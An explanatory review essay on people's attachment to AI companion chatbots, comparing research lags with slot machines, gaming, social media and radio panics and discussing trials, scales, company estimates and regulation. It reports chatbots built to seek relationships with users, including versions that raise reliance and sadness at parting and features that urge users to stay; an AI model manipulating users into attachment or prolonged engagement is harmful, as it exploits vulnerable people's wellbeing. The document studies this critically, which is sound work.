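Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute describe a more precise experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship through jokes, claims of feelings, stories about itself and signs of interest in the user. Written instructions to "be warmer" are imprecise, and a user can talk a model out of following them. So the researchers found a pattern of internal activity in the model Llama 3.1 that corresponded to this behaviour, and added or subtracted it in measured amounts.

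This produced five versions of the model, from cold and formal at −1 to very warm at +1, with the unmodified model at zero. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that warmth rose steadily across the versions and that the replies stayed coherent. The typical model released in 2025 would score about 0.28 on this scale, so the moderately warm versions resembled products people were already using.

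The main trial had 2,028 participants, chosen to match the British adult population. They talked to their assigned version about either personal matters or political questions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later, and 87% completed. Dropout was low for a study of this length, though those who left may have liked the chatbot least.

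The table compares all the warm versions with all the cold ones, averaged over the month. Participants gave ratings on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Difference with the warm versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 points |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not statistically significant) |
| Sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Felt connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
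| Comfortable disclosing personal information | +2.5 |

Ratings for appeal and attachment were highest for moderately warm versions and fell when the model pushed harder for a relationship. Warmth also lost some of its appeal over time. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

Sadness, by contrast, rose by about two points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones, while the feeling of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep wanting to play a game that has stopped being fun. In their view, participants enjoyed the warm chatbot less over time but found it harder to leave.

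The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, which is when attachment theory would predict distress. But they may also have been sorry to see a month-long routine end, and sadness rose even with the cold versions. The extra rise with the warm versions is harder to explain that way, though it was only 0.6 points a week for each full step on the warmth scale.

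Conversation topic affected reliance more than warmth did. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew over the month. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers defined reliance, which included wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on its advice, because people debating British policy had little advice to act on.

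Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychosocial health. Most of them may have had little to improve. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, but only 4% did so every day. The trial measured the effect of a few minutes of use a day on a cross-section of the public, so its results can't establish how several hours a day affects someone who is already isolated.

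A smaller trial by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University did include a group without a chatbot. They assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. On average, the chatbot made no significant difference to people's social lives or relationships, though 183 people are too few to rule out a small effect. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more, but the researchers hadn't assigned that perception, so the trial can't show that it caused the difference.

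### The people who choose companions

Zhang and colleagues studied people who already used a companion service by choice. More than 1,100 Character.AI users completed a survey, and 237 of them also donated their chat histories, so the researchers could examine what people wrote as well as what they remembered.

SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) reports that users who disclosed the most about themselves had the lowest wellbeing, and that the link was strongest among those with few people to talk to. Zhang called AI companionship a "social snack", if not junk food. SmarterArticles goes further and concludes that confiding in a chatbot works "in the wrong direction". A survey at one point in time can't establish that, because people with more to be unhappy about also have more to confide.

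In the study, a language model sorted users' messages by how much they disclosed. The supplement lists suicidal thoughts, abuse, bereavement and sexual assault among the topics of the most revealing messages, and career goals, pets and learning a language among those of less revealing ones. "High self-disclosure" therefore partly measured how much had gone wrong in a person's life. To find out whether confiding did any harm, researchers would have to compare people with similar troubles who confided in a chatbot, in a friend or in nobody.

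Chat logs have their own selection problems. Single people and people with lower wellbeing were more likely to donate theirs. The supplement's text describes donors as more intensive users, but its table shows that intensive users were less likely to donate. The researchers statistically corrected for selection, but this can adjust only for differences that their model captures.

Logs can still show things that surveys miss. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which 92.9% of people showed companionship-style behaviour in their conversations but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship, and takes this as a sign that students underestimate their emotional involvement. The figures appear to come from an earlier version of Zhang's study, whose questionnaire let people choose only one primary use, so someone who picked "entertainment" could also have used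 AI for companionship. The gap is a reason to ask better survey questions, but it is much weaker evidence that users misjudge their own emotional involvement.

### How relief and loneliness can go together

Short studies often find that chatbots help. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues (2025), a conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and people who used one daily for a week kept feeling less lonely afterwards. Surveys, however, often find that companion users are lonelier than other people. In *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, Petrova (2026) reports research that found both benefits and harms.

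Companion app users could be lonelier than non-users simply because lonely people are more likely to download the apps. If people who download an app start at 60 on a loneliness scale from 0 to 100, everyone else is at 40, and the app lowers its users' loneliness to 55, a survey will find users 15 points lonelier than non-users even though the app helped them. Dolan describes a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high support from the app. Both could easily be true if lonely students were the ones who sought it out. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* reports that Danish high school students who had friend-like conversations with chatbots were also lonelier and felt less supported than non-users, which could have the same explanation.

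A chatbot could also harm someone while giving him relief. Suppose each conversation lowers a man's loneliness by five points for the evening, but he stops phoning friends, and his usual level rises by one point a month. An experiment that ends the same evening would show a five-point improvement, while a survey a year later would show his usual level 12 points higher. Both results would be accurate, and he might sincerely recommend the app despite the harm.

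If chatbots make people lonely by replacing friends, people who have friends should be harmed most. Zhang and colleagues instead found the strongest link between disclosure and low wellbeing among people with few human contacts, which fits selection or existing distress better. This doesn't rule out harm, because someone with no friends can still lose the motivation to look for some.

To separate the explanations, researchers need to measure loneliness before people start using a chatbot and keep measuring it for long enough that friendships could change, which is probably more than four weeks. They also need to follow people who stop using it. If dissatisfied users delete the app and leave the study, those who remain will look as if they had benefited.

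### Have any of the scales predicted harm?

None of the seven scales is known to have predicted later harm. Papers on them often use the word "predict", but usually in a statistical sense. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that dependence scores "predicted" lower wellbeing in a survey of people's current state. Cheng and Yu found that attachment "predicted" what people intended to do, with a standardised coefficient of 0.50. Neither result shows that high scorers later become worse off.

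The OpenAI–MIT trial provides the closest thing to a forecast. In exploratory analyses, participants with a stronger tendency to become attached to other people were lonelier at the end, and those who trusted the chatbot more were more emotionally dependent. These user traits could help identify people at risk, but the researchers tested many relationships, so some would have appeared by chance.

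*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes a different candidate, AI attachment dysregulation, which depends less on the strength of a bond than on whether the person can adapt when a particular AI relationship changes. A woman who grieves for her companion and then adjusts would score low, while one who spends months unable to accept the new version or do without the old one would score high. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis rather than a syndrome. To support it, researchers would have to show that inflexibility predicts lasting distress or trouble in daily life better than existing attachment and dependence scores do.

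Questions about control are worth testing in the same way, since Xiao and colleagues found that compulsive social media use predicted later suicidal behaviour better than screen time did. Several chatbot scales already include items on loss of control, but their scores are usually combined with those for items about comfort or missing the chatbot. If researchers report only the total, they may obscure the answers most likely to be useful.

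## How long each step took, and which signals came first

Internet addiction got a name and a questionnaire within about a year. Gaming disorder took 36 years to go from a name to a diagnosis. Neither diagnostic manual yet has a diagnosis for general internet use, social media use or attachment to AI. The table gives the earliest known year for each milestone. Near misses and losses disguised as wins are features of a machine, so diagnosis and prevalence don't apply to them. In those two rows, "first report" means the earliest known description, and the first experiment on players is two columns to the right.

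| Case | First report | Name | First scale or experiment | Official diagnosis | Population survey | Design rule | Lags in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 1953 | By 1988 | 1967 | Does not apply | Does not apply | 1988–89 | Report to experiment: 14; report to rule: about 35 |
| Losses disguised as wins | By 2009 | 2010 | 2010 | Does not apply | Does not apply | 2021 | Name to experiment: under 1; name to rule: 11 |
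| Internet use | 1995 | 1995 | 1996 | Not reached | 2004 | Not reached | Name to scale: 1; name to diagnosis: at least 31 |
| Gaming | 1982 | 1983 | 1990s | 2019 | By 2009 | 2007 | Name to scale: about 10; name to diagnosis: 36 |
| Social media | 2010 | By 2012 | 2012 | Not reached | 2017–18 | 2024 | Report to scale: 2; name to diagnosis: at least 14 |
| AI attachment | 1966 or 2021 | 2022 | 2025 | Not reached | None known | 2025 | Report to scale: 59 or 4; name to diagnosis: at least 4 |

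*The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) describes a 1953 passage by Skinner as probably the first scientific account of near misses. In October 1988, the Los Angeles Times reported that Atlantic City had already banned Universal Distributing's near-miss machines and that Nevada officials were examining them. The machines made up 15,000 of the roughly 100,000 slot machines in Nevada.

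The survey date for gaming comes from Douglas Gentile's national study of Americans aged 8 to 18. The gaming rule is a Chinese one that required online games to cut rewards for minors who played for more than three hours. New York and California passed laws restricting personalised feeds for minors in 2024, and laws requiring AI companions to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts in 2025.

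### Where the count starts

The lag for AI attachment depends almost entirely on the starting date. The first dedicated scales appeared in 2025. That was 59 years after Weizenbaum described ELIZA, but only about four years after the first interview studies of Replika users.

The shorter count is a fairer measure of how promptly researchers worked, because in 1966 no company sold chatbots as companions and Weizenbaum reported no harm to users. The longer count indicates how much warning companies had. Weizenbaum had published his concerns by 1976, so a firm that launched a companion app in 2017 had little reason to be surprised when its users grew attached.

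The lag for near misses varies just as much. Skinner wrote about near misses on mechanical slot machines in 1953. In 1983, Nevada's regulator considered virtual reels, which let manufacturers multiply near misses. Nevada's 1989 rule banned only Universal's method and left clustering legal. Ontario drafted a numerical limit on clustering in 2007. The lag to Nevada's rule is 36 years if counted from 1953 or 6 if counted from 1983, and the lag to Ontario's draft is 54 or 24.

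Losses disguised as wins were named late. Multi-line games spread in Australia in the early 1990s, about 30 years before Britain banned the celebration of these losses on online slots. In 2009 Harrigan and Dixon, in *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play*, counted how often such results occurred on *Lobstermania* but described them as "yet another form of the near miss". They and their colleagues introduced the separate name a year later. Measuring the lag from the naming leaves out most of the time people were playing these games.

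### Which steps were slow

Harms from internet use and social media got names and questionnaires quickly, while the harder steps came late. AI attachment has roughly followed this pattern, with the first scales appearing about three years after the names. Gaming is an exception, because a questionnaire took about a decade to appear.

One likely reason is that the first researchers to write about video game addiction had less to copy. When Soper and Miller wrote about it in 1983, the gambling diagnosis was three years old and the South Oaks Gambling Screen did not exist. By 1996, Kimberly Young could produce a questionnaire almost at once by rewording a recent set of gambling criteria. Far more adults were also using the internet by then than had ever played *Space Invaders* enough to worry a doctor.

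Gambling had a diagnosis in 1980, before it had a screening questionnaire in 1987, so Lesieur and Blume could compare their scores with an official definition. Researchers on internet use and social media wrote the questionnaires first and had no agreed diagnosis to check them against. This may be why they could produce so many scales without settling which was right.

Agreed criteria have been slow to arrive for gaming and internet use. It is too early to say the same of social media, at 14 years, or AI attachment, at 4, because gaming took 36. Three of the four lags have not ended, so an average would mean little. The median is at least 22.5 years and could be much longer.

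Evidence about outcomes has come faster for chatbots than it did for Facebook. The study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges came out 18 years after the site opened. For chatbots, researchers ran randomized trials with hundreds or thousands of people within three years of the first papers on attachment and dependence. But those trials lasted about a month, and even with more money or effort, a month-long trial can't show what three years of daily use does to a person's friendships.

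Product-level measures do not fit the pattern well either. Researchers could count near misses in 1983, but psychologists still disagree about their effect. For chatbots, the first attachment scales appeared in the same year that Kirk and colleagues measured how much relationship-seeking behavior typical models showed. Researchers can measure a product quickly when they have access to it.

Lawmakers often acted without waiting for a diagnosis. China regulated online games 12 years before WHO's members adopted gaming disorder as a diagnosis, and the American laws on feeds and AI companions are not based on any diagnosis. Most of these rules concern minors, for whom politicians need less evidence before they act.

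### Why the slow steps took so long

Lack of access to design records is the best-documented cause of delay for gambling machines. Manufacturers record a game's symbols, odds and prizes in a probability accounting report, or PAR sheet. Harrigan and Dixon wrote that the lack of these sheets had held back research on slot machine design. They used Ontario's freedom of information law to obtain 23 PAR sheets covering versions of four games. They also played the games for about 60 hours, partly because the sheets do not describe sounds or animations.

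The sheets showed that Ontario had approved versions of *Lobstermania* that looked the same to players but returned different shares of the money bet, 85% in some and 96.2% in others. Someone betting a dollar a spin would lose an average of 15 cents a spin on the first kind and 3.8 cents on the second, about a fourfold difference.

Even regulators did not always have the PAR sheets. Multi-line video slots first spread in Australia. According to the Australian Institute of Family Studies' *How electronic gambling machines work*, regulators there left game testing to licensed private agencies and neither examined the PAR sheets directly nor kept them.

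Nevada's regulators, however, knew what the machines displayed and decided most of it was acceptable, so secrecy cannot explain what happened with near misses.

Commercial interest affected some of these decisions, but its effect is harder to measure. The Gambling Commission's *Online games design and reverse withdrawals* reports that when Britain proposed to ban the celebration of returns at or below the stake, 22 operators disagreed and 17 agreed. Seven operators estimated that the changes would take more than a year. One argued that games without such payouts would become extremely volatile and more harmful, although the Commission had proposed to ban only the celebration. The Commission gave the industry nine months and ordered operators to remove any game that missed the deadline. Resistance from companies accounts for little of the 11 years between the name and the rule, because most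 of that time had passed before the Commission made a proposal.

Companies can also delay research by keeping their results to themselves, as the plaintiffs allege Meta did with Project Mercury. But competitors sometimes have a reason to speak up, as Bally and IGT did in Nevada.

Borrowing criteria sped up the early work but delayed later steps. Researchers could quickly reword the gambling criteria to cover gaming, so different groups made their own versions. The resulting lack of a standard helped keep gaming from becoming a full diagnosis in the DSM.

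Changing products made the delays longer. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, argues that research on technology moves more slowly than the technology itself, so by the time scientists close one gap in their knowledge, another has opened. Gambling researchers have had less trouble with this because they can compare money lost on one machine with money lost on another.

Funding is the hardest cause of delay to assess. Orben points out that public alarm attracts money and prestige to research on a new technology, so a shortage of funds cannot fully explain the delay. The money tends to go to the urgent question about the latest product, and theory that would still be useful for the next one is much harder to fund.

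Some of the delay came from real scientific difficulty, and research on near misses is the best example. Côté and colleagues' 2003 experiment is one of the most cited in support of the idea that near misses prolong play, but Pisklak and colleagues noticed a flaw in it. The first phase had 48 spins, with 12 near misses and 9 wins, and every win came directly after a near miss. Participants therefore had a 75% chance of winning on the spin after a near miss, so they had learned a good reason to continue. Casino players have no such reason, because a near miss on a real machine doesn't predict the next spin.

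Pisklak and colleagues then stopped giving rewards and measured how long pigeons, and later people, kept responding. Near misses did not keep either group responding longer than other losses did. In a third experiment, pigeons learned that a certain symbol meant food, but even that symbol did not prolong their responses once the food stopped, so the method may be too insensitive to detect the effect. After 66 years, researchers were still working out how to test Skinner's claim, and the delay did not require anyone to hide evidence.

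The causes of delay therefore differ by step. Closed documents best explain why the effects of disguised losses went unmeasured for so long. Disagreement over what counts as a disorder, together with the long wait between ICD revisions, best explains the delay in recognizing gaming disorder as a diagnosis.

### Five kinds of early signal

Before any of these harms had a recognised measure, several groups held information about it.

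| Signal | Who held it | When, for example | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User complaints and self-help groups | Users and their families | Gamblers Anonymous, 1957; online support group for internet addiction, 1995; chatbot recovery forums, by 2025 | That some people wanted to stop and found it hard | How many there were, or what had caused the trouble |
| Treatment demand | Clinics and helplines | *Space Invaders* cases, 1982; a computer addiction clinic, by 1997 | How serious the worst cases were | How common the problem was among people who never sought help |
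| Insiders' warnings and design documents | Manufacturers, employees and sometimes regulators | Nevada hearing, 1983; Facebook documents, 2021 | What the product did and what its makers expected | Whether users came to harm |
| Company usage data | Companies | Facebook's matched survey, 2019 | What people actually did, including at night or after large losses | How they felt, or what they would have done otherwise |
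| Reactions when a product is withdrawn | Users, and anyone who could observe them | Norway's slot machines, 2006–07; Replika, 2023 | How much people cared, and whether problems declined afterwards | Which feature was responsible |

For digital products, complaints were usually the first signal to become public, because users could post them online without permission. For virtual reels, though, the first detailed warnings came from insiders. Usage data can exist from the day a digital product launches, but outsiders are often the last to see them. Facebook's researchers published their matched survey 15 years after the site opened.

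Treatment demand needs to be compared with how many people use the product. *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect* reports that in 2017 Ontario's gambling helpline received more calls about slot machines than about any other kind of gambling. But slot machines had for years been the biggest kind of gambling in the province, and in 2002–03 they brought in more revenue than all the others combined. They might therefore have generated the most calls even if they were no more harmful than other kinds of gambling.

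A better comparison is the share of each game's revenue that comes from problem gamblers. A 2004 estimate cited by Harrigan and Dixon put it at about 60% for Ontario's slot machines, 53% for horse racing, 22% for casino table games, and 19% for lottery tickets, scratch tickets and sports betting. These figures account for the size of each market, but they do not show whether slot machines create problem gamblers or attract them.

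Insiders can reveal what designers understood. In an interview quoted by Dixon and colleagues, Randy Adams of Anchor Gaming told the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll that players feel they are always winning when "you're putting 25 in and winning 15 back". He was describing a loss disguised as a win, without using the name. But designers may be wrong about whether a feature works, as Skinner may have been about near misses.

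Researchers can test such beliefs against records of real play. Pisklak and colleagues cite an analysis of casino data from 36 people who used electronic roulette terminals. The analysis found no sign that near misses led them to play longer or place more bets. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but these people were gambling with their own money in a real casino, which few laboratory studies can offer, and the casino already had the data.

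### Children "addicted" to radio

All five kinds of signal look useful in hindsight, but people have also raised similar alarms about technologies that hardly anyone now considers dangerous. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study in *The Journal of Pediatrics* of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Many consumed them, she wrote, "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". The children who listened and watched most were more nervous and fearful than the others, had worse general health, and ate and slept badly.

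Orben, who retells the study, reports that Americans owned about 1.5 million radio sets in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. By 1936 about nine in ten New York households had a radio, and children in those homes listened for one to three hours a day. Parents complained that they could not shut the radio out because it was already inside the house.

By addiction, Preston meant a habit that is very hard to break even when the person dreads its after-effects, which is close to the loss of control and continued use despite harm in today's definition of gaming disorder. Her result should still have raised doubts, because a definition that applies to more than half of all children probably covers something ordinary, such as enjoying a frightening story and having trouble sleeping afterwards. The links with health also don't establish that radio caused harm, because anxious or unwell children may have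 spent more time indoors listening to it.

John James DeBoer's doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago added physical evidence. He questioned 738 schoolchildren about radio, had observers watch 486 of them or their peers as they listened, and attached 148 to a modified lie detector that recorded breathing, blood pressure, pulse and the electrical resistance of the skin. Time's *Radio* reported that the children often had violent physical reactions. Dixon and colleagues used a similar skin measurement 70 years later to show that disguised losses excite slot machine players. Such measurements show that a product is exciting, which children's radio thrillers were meant to be.

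Worrying cases also came from clinics. Doctors at two American air force bases saw 30 children, aged 3 to 12, with headaches, stomach aches, constant tiredness and sometimes vomiting. The usual tests found no cause. After several interviews with the parents, the doctors learned that the children watched television for three to six hours every weekday. They blamed this viewing for what they called the "tired-child syndrome" (Time's *Pediatrics*). The symptoms were real, and watching so much television may well have reduced the children's sleep, but these cases are far from enough to show that television is dangerous to children in general.

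Nobody ever properly refuted the alarm about radio. *Chills and thrills* (Dennis, 1998) reviewed what newspapers, magazines and journals published about radio thrillers in the 1930s and 1940s. Many experts thought the programmes were harmless or even good for most listeners, but they had little research to support this. Psychologists showed little interest in the question, and began to study media violence seriously only after television arrived.

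### Orben's cycle of technology panics

Orben argues that this keeps happening because of a cycle with four stages:

1. **Panic creation.** A new technology takes up more and more of children's time, and people link it to some existing worry, such as crime or depression. They tend to assume that technology changes society and that society can do little to change the technology.
2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians gain attention by taking up the cause, and ask scientists to find the answer. In the 1950s the American senator Estes Kefauver made his name partly by investigating comic books.
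3. **Wheel reinvention.** Scientists have no shared theory to build on, so they start with the broadest question, whether the technology harms children. Later they ask which children, which content, and whether unhappy children use it more in the first place.
4. **No progress, then a new panic.** The research is too slow to guide policy. Another technology becomes popular, attention moves to it, and the questions start again.

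The debate about social media and mental health has followed the third stage closely. Researchers began with all screen use and all teenagers, then narrowed their focus to social media and girls, and later tried to find out whether heavy use came before or after the symptoms. Orben quotes a researcher who complained as early as 1951 that with each new medium "we seem to go through the same stages".

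Gambling machines fit the cycle less well. The alarm was mostly about adults, and research on slot machines continued long after newer technologies had appeared. Researchers on gaming and the internet also built on earlier work, copying the gambling criteria almost word for word. But they didn't carry over what had been learned from using those criteria, including that the South Oaks Gambling Screen had produced false positives in the general population.

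The cycle explains why alarms recur, but it cannot show whether a particular alarm is justified. Whether a technology was harmful or harmless, people would worry, politicians would make the same speeches, and scientists would be just as slow. Orben does not claim that new technologies are safe, and warns that a truly harmful one will eventually come along.

### The cases that nobody studies

The six cases in the table are a biased sample, since each is there only because people kept taking it seriously. This kind of selection nearly always makes early warnings look wise and institutions look slow.

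Studying only the technologies that proved harmful can make early complaints seem more predictive than they were. Suppose there are 100 new technologies, some users of each say they are addicted, and 10 of the technologies later cause serious harm. A historian who studies only those 10 will find that complaints came first every time. But someone who predicted serious harm whenever users complained would have been right only one time in ten. Treating a positive questionnaire result as a diagnosis is the same mistake. To learn how well complaints predict harm, we also need to count the complaints that no serious harm followed.

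The European Environment Agency had this difficulty with its reports on early warnings about health and environmental hazards. Every case in the first volume, published in 2001, was a real hazard that authorities had failed to act on. The editors had invited industry to suggest cases of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, searched for such cases.

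Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm and accepted only four as such: saccharin, food irradiation, a corn disease, and the American response to swine flu in 1976. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still uncertain. Others had led to no government action, such as the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare, and suggest that some industry groups deliberately exaggerate their number to create doubt.

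The count is low largely because a false alarm was defined as a case with both government regulation and strong evidence that the risk did not exist. Proving that something is harmless is very hard, so uncertain cases went into another category. An alarm that frightened parents for a decade but never led to regulation could not count. Under this definition, radio drama and most other media panics would not be false alarms. The figure of four in 88 is therefore little help in estimating the chance that worries over AI companions are exaggerated.

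Regulation does not prove that an alarm was justified, either. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring about laws restricting them. Orben notes that youth aggression remained a problem afterwards.

### Telling radio from slot machines

Several of the most striking signals did not distinguish radio drama in 1941 from slot machines in 1983. Both products excited people and had spread widely, and experts had used the word "addiction" about both radio and gambling.

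Asking who was complaining would have helped. The alarm about radio came largely from parents, doctors and commentators on behalf of children, whereas gamblers themselves had been meeting for a quarter of a century to help one another stop. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a new technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young, which is a reason to give users' complaints more weight than onlookers'. Onlookers' complaints still matter, because partners and parents often notice harm that users play down.

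The harms attributed to radio were also harder to verify than a gambler's debts, which can be checked against a bank statement. Nervousness and poor sleep are real, but they have many causes, and a worried parent may notice them more after reading about radio. Chatbots are closer to radio, because much of the alleged harm is loneliness or lost friendships. Some cases have involved deaths, but establishing what caused a death is harder than confirming that it happened.

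The clearest difference would have been in the products themselves. Radio writers ended episodes at an exciting moment to bring children back, but the children could tell that the story had stopped. A player at a slot machine with virtual reels could not tell that the jackpot symbol was much rarer than it looked, though an official could have seen this in 1983 from the reel layout alone.

Usage data would have helped if the official had looked at how use was distributed among users. Average hours are a weak signal, because children listened to the radio for hours and most came to no obvious harm. If a small group accounts for most of the spending, as problem gamblers later appeared to do on Ontario's machines, the business may depend on people who cannot stop. Nevada's regulators had no estimate of this share in 1983, although casinos could have started to collect the data.

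Taking a product away is the test that people most easily misread. Radio listeners would have protested if their favourite serials had gone off the air, just as Replika's users did in 2023, so protest alone is weak evidence of harm. How users are doing some months later matters more. In Norway, gambling problems declined after the slot machines had gone. Nobody carried out a comparable study of radio, and researchers have recorded AI companion users' first month of distress much better than the year that followed.

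## Monitoring that could shorten the delay for AI relationships

Users, clinics and companies each held some of the evidence about earlier technologies for years before researchers could combine it. In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, Orben and Matias (2025) propose ways to collect such evidence sooner. Their article in *Science* opens with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died by suicide in 2017. A coroner's inquest attributed her death to "depression and the negative effects of online content", while scientists were still debating whether digital technologies harm people. Her father had her phone, but technology companies took years to give the coroner data about her last months, according to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*.

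### Orben and Matias's proposals

The University of Cambridge, where Orben works, summarises the problem as a cycle. Companies invest too little in safety research, so the work falls to independent scientists who lack money and data. Good causal evidence then arrives late, so governments struggle to regulate, which gives companies even less reason to fund the research.

Orben and Matias would start with public registries where people can report harm from a technology, much as they report car crashes and polluted rivers. Officials could also add a question about AI to records they already keep, such as those on deaths or domestic violence.

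They would also test remedies while researchers are still gathering evidence of harm. Scientists now usually have to show that a feature causes harm before anyone tries a safer version. A companion chatbot company could, for example, randomly give some users a version that never urges them to stay, before anyone knows whether the urging matters. If those users became less lonely than the others, the result would also be evidence about the feature.

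The most contentious proposal is "minimum viable evidence", meaning the least evidence that should be enough to start testing remedies. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts would set this threshold. If a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret, the panel would lower the threshold for that company's products. Companies now gain by withholding data because a lack of evidence tends to protect them, and this rule would put them at a disadvantage for doing so.

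### Would a low threshold reward false alarms?

Mary Preston's 1941 study of children "addicted" to radio dramas would probably have met a low threshold, because it had hundreds of participants, worrying symptoms and a plausible explanation. Worries about AI companions could turn out the same way, since the review that Dolan describes did not find that people's bonds with chatbots amount to attachment or addiction. UDLAP's *Translating Scientific Evidence into Effective Policies for Health and Technology* summarises Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski's more cautious 2026 position. They warn that policies made without better data may rest on misleading information and take away real benefits, though they accept that doing nothing may let harm continue.

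The threshold is for starting a test, a much smaller step than banning a product. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, describes a "Bad if true" list on which possible harms would move up, down or off as evidence came in. An entry would alert researchers and companies to a problem without confirming it.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the remedy. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 alarms point to real harms, that testing a remedy costs $1 million, and that catching a real harm early saves $50 million. Testing remedies for all 100 would cost $100 million and save $500 million. But if officials banned all 100 products, and each needless ban cost the public $20 million in lost benefits, the 90 false alarms would cost $1.8 billion. A low threshold for acting therefore makes sense when a remedy is cheap and the company can reverse it, but a ban should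 require a much higher one.

This reply has two weaknesses. First, it depends on someone removing entries from the list when the evidence fails, but earlier alarms seldom ended that way, because people just lost interest in them. Second, a company's refusal to share data does not make its product more dangerous. Lowering the threshold for companies that refuse is defensible as an incentive to share, but a panel would have to distinguish a company that won't cooperate from a small one that lacks the staff.

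### What the companies count

OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before its joint research with MIT, according to The New York Times. One researcher described the work as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find".

OpenAI first published an estimate of attachment on 27 October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time (Platformer, *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*), so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

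Later publications have not updated the figure. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new share for attachment. If the share had stayed the same, it would have amounted to about 1.35 million users. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (updated October 2026) sorts messages by topic and by whether users are asking for information, requesting a task or expressing themselves. None of these categories measures attachment, since even messages in which users express themselves can be about unrelated subjects such as football.

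The weekly figure also doesn't measure what share of users show signs of attachment over a year. That share could range from 0.15%, if the same people are flagged every week, to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if different people are flagged each week. The low end would mean a small group with a lasting bond, and the high end a large group who each showed signs in only one week. OpenAI could find out by counting how many of the users it flags in one week are flagged again later.

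Anthropic counts conversations instead of users. It had its model Claude Opus 4.5 rate about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, after filtering out purely technical ones. The model rated attachment as severe in about 1 in 1,200 conversations (0.08%) and as mild in about 1 in 150. These rates don't show how many people are affected, because ten conversations with severe attachment could come from ten people or from one person who talks to Claude every day.

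Anthropic also looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share that could have distorted the user's beliefs, values or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025. *Who's in Charge?*, the paper reporting this analysis, warns that the kinds of people giving feedback may have changed, and does not attribute the rise to any model version. Anthropic had to use this less representative sample because it keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. Deleting them protects users' privacy but makes it harder to study how use changes over time.

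Several larger percentages describe something broader than attachment. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classified 2.9% of conversations as emotional or personal, and companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. The paper did not study dependence. A University of Michigan article reports a later analysis in which people sought personal advice in about 6% of Claude conversations. Gizmodo reports that users treated ChatGPT as a therapist or friend in about 2% of messages. Faisal's *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI document put the share of conversations seeking life advice at about 15%. These figures can all be accurate, because someone can ask a chatbot whether to take a job in another city without being attached to it.

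Attachment usually develops over weeks or months, so a system that checks one conversation at a time will miss some of it. OpenAI has a tool that connects signs of risk across conversations, but it covered only self-harm and harm to others when OpenAI described it.

### What regulators and surveys collect

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta Platforms, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to provide information about their companion chatbots (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the FTC asked, among other things, how the companies measure, test and monitor negative effects before and after release. The answers could show whether the companies have better data on attachment than they have published.

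The FTC is particularly interested in children and teenagers, so the inquiry may reveal less about adults. Luka, which makes Replika, did not receive an order. Such studies can also take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. In October 2026 it also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, but over safety incidents, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports.

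California's SB 243 was the second state law on companion chatbots, after New York's, and the first to require specific safety protocols, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. As signed, it also requires companies to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027. They must describe how they handle users' suicidal thoughts and report how many times they referred users to a crisis service.

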